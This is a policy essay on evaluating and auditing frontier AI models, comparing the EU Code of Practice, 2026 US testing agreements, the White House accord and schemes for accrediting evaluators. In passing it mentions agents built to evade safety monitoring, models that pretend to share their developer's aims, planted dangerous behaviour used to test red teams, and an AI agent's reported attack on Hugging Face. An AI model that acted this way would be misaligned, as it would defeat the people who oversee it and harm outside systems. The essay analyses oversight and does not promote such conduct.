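The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Best practice is what providers of the most capable AI models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks at the time. Read literally, this definition means a provider could breach the Code by using a good method that all its competitors use. Providers also influence the baseline, because a method counts as best practice only if they accept it.

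However, the law often uses standards that change over time. EU data protection law requires companies to take account of the state of the art when they secure personal data, and regulators have fined companies for falling short. Regulators didn't need a list of approved security software because the worst cases were obvious. Some cases in AI testing are obvious too. For example, a company would struggle to defend judging a leading model's hacking ability on Cybench alone after such models had solved all of it.

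The Code makes enforcement easier by requiring signatories to record why they relied on a particular method and to give that record to the AI Office on request. Their Model Reports should also let the office compare what each company did. If four companies gave a model 100 million tokens for a hacking test and a fifth gave it 5 million, the fifth would have to explain why. Companies must also update their reports when better evaluation methods cast doubt on earlier results, even if the original assessment was good at release.

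Suppose a company reports that its model solves 15% of a set of hacking tasks. The AI Office gets access to the model, and its experts rerun the same tasks with better tools and ten times the computation. If the model now solves 60%, the company has probably failed to elicit its capabilities properly, and the office can show this without defining the state of the art in the abstract. The experts would still have to show that those tools were available when the company ran its test.

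The Commission could find it hard to prove which evaluation methods were best at the time of a breach. It normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and its investigations can restart that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting court cases. In 2031 it might have to prove what the best methods were in the autumn of 2026, when a hacking test could go out of date within months. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual turnover, but only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a company that had made a reasonable choice between two current methods would have a good defence.

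On this evidence, the standard is precise enough to identify a company that is far behind but too vague to settle close cases. A first fine is more likely to be for something concrete, such as refusing access, giving false information or skipping an outside evaluation without meeting the conditions for doing so. The vagueness matters more for companies that have not signed the Code, because Article 55 alone specifies much less than Appendix 3.

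In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov and colleagues proposed a way to make the standard more precise. The EU would set up a permanent taskforce within the bodies created by the AI Act to update evaluation standards as risks change. If the taskforce published dated guidance, companies would know what the AI Office expected of them, and a court could look up what counted as good practice in a given month.

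Companies might do only what a taskforce's latest guidance described, even when they knew of a better method. This problem would be smaller if the taskforce wrote about methods, such as how much effort to put into elicitation or when a benchmark has become too easy, and left the tests to the evaluators. The guidance would also go out of date if the members met too rarely, and the taskforce would compete with the AI Office and outside evaluators for the same few experts.

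The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Its name is similar to that of the body Paskov and colleagues had in mind. Its members know the practical difficulties, but they are the companies that the standards are meant to restrain. The Scientific Panel is closer to what Paskov and colleagues had in mind, because its members are independent of the providers. The Act already tasks the panel with helping to develop methods for evaluating general-purpose models, including benchmarks, so the panel could publish dated guidance without a new law.

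## Undisclosed tests and outside auditors in the United States in 2026

The United States has no federal law like Article 55, and President Trump opposes passing one. During 2026 his administration instead made several voluntary arrangements with AI companies. Under some of them the government tests new models before release, and under another the companies hire outsiders to check their safety work. The government has kept its testing framework secret, and it lets the companies decide most of what the outsiders will do.

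### From testing agreements to an unpublished framework

On 5 May the government announced that CAISI would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) calls this a policy shift because the administration had previously taken a hands-off approach. However, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and officials described the May agreements as renegotiated versions of ones from Joe Biden's presidency.

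In an executive order signed in early June, Trump asked companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), national security agencies could get early access to the systems most capable of hacking, but the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The 30-day window contains about 21 working days, roughly the minimum the EU's Code of Practice suggests for evaluating a single risk.

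A framework for these reviews was due by 1 August. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the review process was still unclear, as were which models counted as frontier models and whether the scheme was really voluntary. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final. It would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the testing metrics and start date were also secret. The framework concerns models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September, and there was no sign of a release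 by early December.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government gives every model the same hacking tasks or lets experts decide what to try. CAISI has used both approaches. It has run benchmarks on many models and had red-teamers write new attacks for a single agent.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep a realistic hacking test secret. It contains usable knowledge, such as a working route into a common type of network, and publishing it would show an adversary which abilities the government knows how to detect. Secret tests also stay informative for longer, because developers can't train models on them.

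Both reasons apply much more to the tasks than to the rules for using them. In its AITE programme, NIST hides the questions but not the scoring metric or the results. The EU publishes the rules for threat-led tests of banks, but not the findings. The White House has withheld both the rules and the tasks.

Some of the framework's rules could also be sensitive. If it covers only models above a certain score on a hacking benchmark, for example, a developer who knew the score could present a model that falls just short of it. But the White House let some developers see the framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported the invitation on the day of the announcement, and according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the companies that have read the framework are the big ones. If it describes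 the tests, the developers with the most reason to prepare for them have seen the description. If it describes only the procedure, publishing it would reveal little that is sensitive. If the White House showed the companies only a harmless part, it could publish that part.

The first drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't find faulty tasks the way they did in SWE-bench Verified. A company under test might notice one, but it has little reason to report a fault that makes its model look safer.

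Results are also hard to compare. UK AISI published how long its Zero Energy runs took, what they cost and what had gone wrong in the set-up. If CAISI tested the same models and reached a different conclusion, the two institutes could compare their methods privately, but nobody else would know whether the tests, the computing budget or the access explained the difference. The public may not learn that a company declined the review.

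The lack of notice hurts smaller developers. Stan reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published. Review before release matters most for open-source models, because nobody can recall their weights once people have downloaded them. A start-up willing to volunteer a model doesn't know whether it qualifies, what to hand over or how long to delay its launch.

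### What the accord promises about auditors

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

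Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats. It must also make sure its models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board receives reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

*President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's one-sentence promise about outside auditors. Companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

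Under the sentence, a company could keep its promise by choosing either an auditor or an evaluator, who do different jobs. An auditor, in the usual sense, compares records with a set of criteria and gives an opinion on whether the company met them, while an evaluator tests the model. An accountant may not know how to attack a model, and a red-teamer may not know how to check whether a company's records are complete.

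The words "as intended" also matter, because the company decides what is intended. If its monitoring is meant to flag only attempts to copy the model's weights, an assessor can find that it works perfectly even if it doesn't flag the model breaking into someone else's server. Common Criteria laboratories face the same limit when they examine a product only against the vendor's own security target.

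The accord leaves most other questions open, as a comparison with the EU's Code shows.

| Question | White House accord | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who may carry out the assessment? | Not defined | Experts on the risk with experience of evaluating models |
| What does independence mean? | Not defined | Financial and operational independence, and freedom to reach their own conclusions |
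| What do the outsiders examine? | The company's controls | The model itself, risk by risk |
| How long do they take? | No minimum | At least 20 business days for most risks |
| Who receives the findings? | A committee of the company's board | The EU AI Office |

TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their evaluators, need not publish the findings and face no stated penalty for breaking the agreement. The Code also lets companies choose their evaluators, but requires them to explain the choice to a regulator.

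### Two assessments that keep the same promise

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that two developers could meet the commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the point is easy to check with an invented example.

Two companies use the same monitoring program, which is meant to stop AI agents that try to reach outside systems without permission. The first company hires the consultancy that helped design the program. Two consultants spend two weeks reading the company's policies and check 25 days picked at random from the past year. On each of those days, the program was switched on and staff dealt with every alert within 48 hours. The consultants report no exceptions.

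The second company gives an independent team three months and the same access as its own staff. The team builds agents that try to get past the monitoring program in 200 ways. The program stops 130 of them, and the team reports a 35% failure rate.

Both companies had an outsider assess whether their controls were working. A customer who saw only the two summaries would trust the first company more, although its program has the same weakness. The twenty-five clean days in the first report show, with 95% confidence, only that the program was off on fewer than about 11% of days. They provide no evidence about how many break-ins the program would stop while it was on.

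This difference also affects the price of an audit. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues for rules on audits under the accord, partly to protect careful auditors from others who undercut them. If any report satisfies the promise, a careful audit costs a company more and is more likely to embarrass it. Proposals for deciding who may audit AI companies try to remove the incentive to choose a cheaper, less careful auditor.

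### How one signatory has started

Anthropic's arrangements are closer to the second company's. METR's staff get access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic expects evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It also thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

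These are Anthropic's criteria, and another signatory could write looser ones. Anthropic's own choices are also open to dispute under them. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. It also has many other clients, and a bad report on Claude would not ruin it. The accord does not define independence, so it is unclear whether Accenture qualifies. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying for them.

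Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership on 18 September, eleven days before the accord, so at least in this case the accord did not prompt the outside assessment.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the dates on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

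| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee for a compliance review |

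The auditors have no deadline for starting or finishing their work. Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will check, so an auditor who started in early January might have nothing to audit against. Hiring early could be useful if the auditor points out gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor who helps to write them will later be judging their own work, as the consultants did in the invented example.

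A company that began its search on the day of the announcement would have about 19 working days to hire an auditor. The EU's Code gives 20 business days as an example of how long to keep a public call for evaluators open. The companies had known since September that they would need an auditor, but the short deadline favours auditors they already work with.

### The case for voluntary commitments

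The administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, the vice president said on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). One reason Trump gave is that the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the legislative ideas in an earlier congressional report obsolete. Trump also thinks the companies have enough to lose. He called the accord "morally binding" and expects them to police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

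Johnson's argument has some force. The EU needed more than three years to get its first standard for high-risk AI, while the accord went from signature to its first deadlines in about three months. The signatories can also change the accord without an act of Congress. It allows for later legislation, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open.

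Trump's point about complexity is weaker, because UK AISI and METR have repeatedly examined these models from outside, and CAISI's own agreements depend on its ability to do the same. The accord's promise to hire outsiders would also be pointless if they could not assess the models.

The companies do risk lawsuits, such as the class action OpenAI faces over its agent's attack on Hugging Face. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and it is hard to sue a company for breaking a promise that almost any assessment would fulfil. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

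### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

After signing the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

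The waiting period in Amodei's rule would be two to three times as long as the review window in the June order. It would also come earlier, while the model was still inside the company, whereas the order covers models about to be released. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing, too early for a launch review to have helped. Evaluators would still need suitable tests in advance, since UK AISI took five months to build Zero Energy.

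David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic already has evaluators at work, so a law requiring them would cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. Smaller companies would also bear a heavier burden. If outside evaluation cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion and half of revenue at a start-up with $10 million.

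However, the proposal applies to frontier developers, and a start-up of that size is unlikely to be one unless the law defines the frontier badly. The proposal would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Even if Sacks is right about who would benefit from the rules, that does not show that outside testing is unnecessary.

Voluntary arrangements can favour large companies too. The big developers have read a testing framework that most smaller rivals have not, and the accord's six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. A law would at least have to be public, and smaller companies could lobby against it.

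The power to block training would also influence the choice of tests. A company that lost months of work because of an expert panel's general impression of its model would go to court, and the government would want evidence that a judge could follow and another team could reproduce. Experts could still supply it if they found a specific failure and recorded how to repeat it. If they had only a general judgement that the risk was too high, the government would be tempted to use a fixed test with a pass mark instead, and companies would then know what to aim for.

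## Accrediting evaluators instead of standardising tests

The White House accord promises outside auditors but does not specify who may act as one. A regulator could settle that question without prescribing any tests, by setting qualifications and rules of conduct for auditors and letting them choose how to examine AI models. Governments regulate surgeons in much the same way, licensing them but letting them decide how to operate.

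Accrediting evaluators is attractive because a list of attacks can go out of date within months, while a good tester keeps learning new ones. But the approach works only if somebody can recognise good testers, enough testers qualify, testers stay honest when paid by the company they are testing, and regulators can compare different testers' results.

### What an accreditation body checks

Most countries have a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom. The United States has several, including ANAB. These bodies use international standards to assess the organisations that test products, not the products themselves. They also review one another so that countries can accept results from each other's laboratories.

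ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Assessors, usually specialists in the laboratory's field, read its procedures, check equipment and training records, interview staff and watch them carry out a test. They also pick old reports and try to trace each result back to the original measurement. The laboratory has to show that it deals with threats to its impartiality, estimates the uncertainty of its results and handles complaints. Assessors come back regularly.

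Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers only the kinds of test listed in a laboratory's scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water may not be accredited to measure it in paint. The standard also requires a laboratory to validate any method it invents, for instance on samples whose contents it already knows, and to compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Laboratories usually do this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results.

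ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies such as those that examine lifts, leaves more to judgement. Inspectors may check an item against specific requirements, or use their professional judgement to decide whether it meets general ones. A virologist who spends four weeks with a model and then judges whether it is too dangerous to release is doing work closer to inspection than to laboratory testing. The 2012 edition classifies inspection bodies by independence. Type A bodies are independent of everyone with an interest in the items they inspect, while types B and C have ties to an organisation that makes, owns or uses such items.

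In AI, accreditation bodies have so far worked mainly with firms that certify management systems, rather than with laboratories or inspectors. These firms check how companies manage AI against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and may never test a model themselves. ISO (2025) published extra requirements for them, ISO/IEC 42006, which cover impartiality, conflicts of interest and auditors' technical knowledge, according to iTeh. Schellman, an American assessment firm, was the first that ANAB accredited for this work, and UKAS has been developing its own accreditation.

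### How Britain approves penetration testers

Penetration testing is the closest working example of licensing testers while letting them choose their attacks. CREST, a non-profit membership body based in Britain, approves companies that do this work and calls the approval accreditation, although it is not a national accreditation body. CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025) defines an accredited company as one that has passed an audit of its quality processes, data handling and technical methodologies. CREST says approved companies then go through a lighter renewal every year.

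CREST also examines individual testers, and its complaints procedure gives clients some recourse. CREST acknowledges a complaint within three working days and aims to deal with most within eight weeks. Its investigator can demand evidence and interview staff at the company complained about, and the company can respond to the initial findings. CREST can suspend or expel the company, which may appeal to a council that excludes the managers who made the decision. Details stay confidential, though CREST may inform relevant outsiders of an expulsion.

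The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a stricter scheme, CHECK. It is mandatory for government and public-sector systems that hold classified data, according to *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025). NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires testers to hold a professional title and security clearance, and team leaders to hold a higher title. A company applying to join must also submit two recent test reports written by its proposed team leader, according to The Cyber Scheme (2025), which runs some of the exams.

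CHECK testers agree the scope and the threats with the customer, write their own strategy and keep it under review as they work. But the NCSC requires a test of computer infrastructure to include at least mapping the network, looking for weaknesses, exploiting them and then doing what a real attacker would do next. Testers who rely heavily on automated scanners without interpreting the results do not meet the standard. Reports must rate the risk from each weakness on a four-level scale and propose a solution. CHECK therefore fixes part of the procedure and the report as well as the testers' qualifications.

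The scheme also makes it harder for a customer to hide weaknesses by narrowing the test. If a customer insists on a test that won't show how vulnerable its system is, the testers must record their advice and the customer's decision in the report. They must also list any restrictions that affected their work. The NCSC has a right to copies of reports, so an expert who isn't paying for the test might read the report.

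### When the exam leaked

An exam for testers is a fixed test, and it can leak like an AI benchmark. In August 2020, hundreds of files carrying the name of NCC Group, a large British security company and CREST member, appeared on two file-sharing sites. Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* reports that CREST's investigator found content related to CREST exams in 25 of the files. One file included the line "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*.

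After a year, CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. It held the company "vicariously responsible", according to PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage*. CREST found no evidence that the company had known about the breaches or that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage. It imposed new security and process requirements on NCC Group but did not expel it.

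The case also tested whether a profession can discipline its own members. The chair of CREST's British arm was a director at NCC Group and had to withdraw from the investigation. The panel that made the recommendations came from other member companies. CREST's president replied that the investigator had no previous connection with the security industry, and that all members pay the same fee, so large members have no extra financial influence. In May 2021 CREST refused to publish the investigator's full report, which angered many in the industry, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). CREST published a statement and its own report that August.

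### Four schemes for AI

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, its term for checking and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. It could certify individual professionals, certify the processes they use, or rely on accreditation of whole firms. It chose to start with individuals and judged the market not yet mature enough for the other two. It warned that certifying a process could imply a consensus on best practice that does not exist, and would make it harder for firms to update their methods. The government asked a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework first. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the consortium had divided up the work by mid-2026, with BCS, the professional body for IT, leading on professional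 standards.

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that businesses sell or use, has progressed further. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, writes the standard and approves the auditors. The auditors review the agent's code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that does this work. AIUC then attacks the agent with thousands of prompts. It repeats its technical tests at least quarterly and updates the standard every quarter. Certified companies include the accountancy firm KPMG and the accounting software firm BlackLine (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is piloting a joint offering with AIUC and expects a full launch in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

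*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. Auditors would examine the whole of each company that develops the most capable models, including models it uses only internally. They would follow a standardised process but choose their own methods and adjust the scope as problems emerged. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence its conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the two upper levels are not yet feasible. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second, in the near term, for the leading companies.

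It also proposes an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiers and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. This body is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The paper's many authors include employees of AIUC and of several organisations that evaluate models, so some work for potential auditors.

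California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state license private bodies to check AI developers. Later versions call them independent verification organisations. Each would write its own standards and a plan for applying them, and the state would approve the plan and could withdraw the licence. The original version also gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to choose the most lenient verifier. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025.

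| Scheme | Who sets the criteria | Who pays the auditor | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK roadmap | Consortium convened by the government | Company that wants the assurance | Consortium working on ethics and skills |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, advised by a group of security executives | Company that wants the certificate | Approved auditors, certified agents, quarterly tests |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Accreditation programme and an oversight body with government-approved standards | Usually the developer at present; the authors want alternatives | Proposal only |
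| SB 813 | Licensed private bodies, with state approval | Most likely the developer | Stalled bill |

### Certifying competence while methods are unsettled

People have wanted a way to recognise good evaluators for several years. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed out that there was no clear framework showing which outside evaluators were trustworthy, and in which areas. At the same event Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google DeepMind and former penetration tester, said that penetration testing has rules for disclosing flaws, whereas the practice in AI is ad hoc.

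One objection to accrediting evaluators is that nobody can certify mastery of methods that the field has not agreed on. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models for deception, called AI evaluation a nascent field whose results may not generalise in a submission to NIST, but it also asked for "assurance requirements for evaluators", which it compared with the checks that EU notified bodies undergo.

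These positions are compatible if a scheme certifies only skills that do not depend on a particular method, such as careful record-keeping and protecting a developer's secrets. But a team that is good at both may still fail to find a model's dangerous behaviour. The British government's decision to begin with ethics and skills reflects how little else it could certify with confidence.

Proficiency testing could measure the ability to find flaws directly. An accreditation body would give each team several models in which it had planted dangerous behaviour and count how many the team caught. Kaur's proposal for measuring red teams' hit rates, described at the start, is essentially the same. Suppose the body uses ten such models and passes any team that catches at least seven. A team that catches 80% of flaws on average would pass about 88% of the time, and one that catches only half would pass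 about 17% of the time.

That filter is useful but labour-intensive. At 20 business days per model, the ten tests would take a team 200 days, nearly a full working year. Shorter exercises would favour teams that are good at finding shallow flaws quickly. The planted behaviour might also be easier or harder to find than problematic behaviour in a real model. The organisers would also need new models for each round, because teams would talk to one another, as CREST's candidates did.

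Teams' skills would also go out of date, so a certificate might mean little within a year. CHECK at least plans for this by reviewing its standard every year. Apollo Research suggests a complementary approach, in which a public agency collects reports of accidents and near misses and uses them to review both the tests and the evaluators who ran them. This would reward evaluators for accurate assessments rather than good paperwork, but a regulator would have to wait for accidents or near misses to happen, and serious accidents may be too rare to rank many teams.

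### Independence when the developer pays

A company that commissions a penetration test usually wants to know its weaknesses, because it will suffer if criminals get in. It is therefore relatively harmless that the company pays its own tester. An AI developer also suffers when its model causes harm, but much of that harm may fall on other people, and a bad report can delay a launch. The success of CREST and CHECK is therefore weak evidence that accredited evaluators would stay independent of AI developers.

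AIUC-1 shows how incentives in certification can conflict. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps the client fix gaps before testing the result, though Schellman's own auditors act only as assessors. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that wanted good ratings paid for them.

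AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent fails. That is a better answer than a code of ethics, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears and how many certified companies buy the insurance. The incentive also covers only harm that leads to a claim, so an agent that gives thousands of people slightly worse service without their noticing might never cost an insurer anything.

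Financial auditing has the longest record of professionals being paid by the companies they assess. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's most respected accountancy firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. Its accountants had all the necessary licences, but the firm earned more from Enron in consulting fees than from the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and making a committee of each company's board of directors, instead of its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

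Inspection seems to help, though slowly. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits examined in 2024, more than two decades after the reform. The board found a significant decrease in its 2025 inspections, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the 39% figure overstates the rate for audits in general. A poorly supported opinion may also still be correct.

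Quality is also under pressure where oversight is lighter. Accountants also produce SOC 2 reports, which describe a company's controls over its information systems and which AI vendors commonly show to customers. The Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants have warned that the push for high volumes of this work may reduce quality and objectivity. It also reports that the profession has since issued guidance to help peer reviewers spot the problem.

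Changing who pays evaluators may improve evaluations more than requiring higher qualifications. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who had to meet the regulator's requirements. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

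A similar scheme for AI could charge developers a fee and let a public body choose the evaluator from an accredited list. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry. Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factories because there are few evaluators and developers must trust them with their most valuable secrets.

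### What accreditation does for comparability

Accrediting laboratories helps make their results comparable when there is a right answer, such as the amount of lead in a sample. A laboratory that keeps getting the wrong answer in proficiency tests has to find out why. An open-ended assessment of a model has no such answer. CHECK reports all use the same four risk levels, but testers have to consider the customer's circumstances when assigning them, so a "high" at a hospital need not mean the same thing as a "high" at a tax office.

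Readers would learn from an assurance level how deeply auditors had looked and how far they had relied on the company's word. They would not learn which of two models was safer, just as Common Criteria levels do not show which of two security products is more secure. The AAL proposal reduces the risk of misreading by attaching conditions to each conclusion, so that the conclusion would lapse if, for example, a new model replaced the one under review.

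AIUC-1 results should be easier to compare because one organisation runs the technical tests on every agent. But this comes from centralising the tests, not from accrediting people to design their own. Even so, Zeltser notes that the framework does not define "AI agent" and that the vendor decides which tools and data the certificate covers. One company might certify an agent that only reads invoices, while a competitor certifies one that can pay them.

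Accreditation could still let regulators accept one another's assessments of AI models without ranking the models, as EU authorities do with threat-led tests of banks. It would not help a regulator set one limit for all developers or a customer choose between two models.

### Whether it would shrink the pool of experts

The UK government found that assurance firms, especially small ones, were already struggling to recruit people with the right mix of skills. Research for its roadmap found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing, and firms mostly train their own staff. On the earlier estimate, evaluating the most capable models in the EU would take about 22 full-time teams. If only 30 teams in the world could do the work, an accreditation scheme that lost a third of them to exams and paperwork would leave 20, fewer than needed.

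Accreditation requirements can accumulate. A CHECK team leader, for example, needs a senior title, government clearance and permanent employment at a single CHECK company. These conditions are sensible for testing classified systems, but similar rules for AI might exclude university researchers, foreign specialists and biologists who are willing to help for a month but don't want to change careers. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude others, because many of the best evaluators have worked for the developers.

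Supporters reply that a recognised qualification attracts newcomers, who currently have no way of proving their skill. Brundage and colleagues propose specialist endorsements, so the biologist could qualify to assess biological risks without knowing how to audit a company's governance. CREST has an entry-level status for companies that are not yet full members, but its complaints procedure does not cover them, so their clients have less protection.

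Whether the pool of evaluators shrinks depends largely on what the licence is for. If only accredited teams may sign an official report, other people can still look for flaws. The university researchers who found ROCA and the engineers who caught Volkswagen did not need a regulator's accreditation. But if companies give access only to accredited evaluators, outsiders like these will find much less. The legal protection that Brundage and colleagues recommend for researchers could also favour accredited evaluators, because it would depend on following established best practice. A court might treat accreditation as the simplest proof of that and leave other researchers without protection.

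### The assurance industry's proposal

The firms that would sell accredited assessments are among the strongest supporters of accreditation. After the accord, Desai called for minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, transparent methods and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". Desai also asked for reports to state what assessors had left out. These requests are reasonable, and meeting them would have exposed the weak assessment in the earlier example of two companies with the same monitoring program.

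They would also help Desai's own firm, Schellman, which sells such assessments and was the first approved auditor for AIUC-1. Desai disclosed the commercial interest, and called the AICPA and AIUC's joint offering a promising step. When the software company Fieldguide (2026) announced its AIUC-1 certificate, its press release quoted Desai praising the rigour of the testing. A financial regulator would be uneasy about an assessor appearing in a client's advertising, although this does not necessarily mean the assessor was lenient.

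Companies that test models have a similar interest. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked auditing protocols seventh for importance and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells both auditing and red-teaming. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers had to consider whether the conflict had influenced the recommendations.

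The commercial interest affects the details more than the principle. Existing accreditation for AI mainly covers management systems, so requiring the accord's signatories to hire accredited auditors by 31 December would favour firms that know how to check procedures. It could exclude groups such as METR, which have far more experience of testing frontier models. Desai accepts that neither auditors nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified for every part of the work. A scheme that reflected this would accredit teams that combine the two, and its designers would have to develop a way of assessing the technical evaluators almost from scratch.
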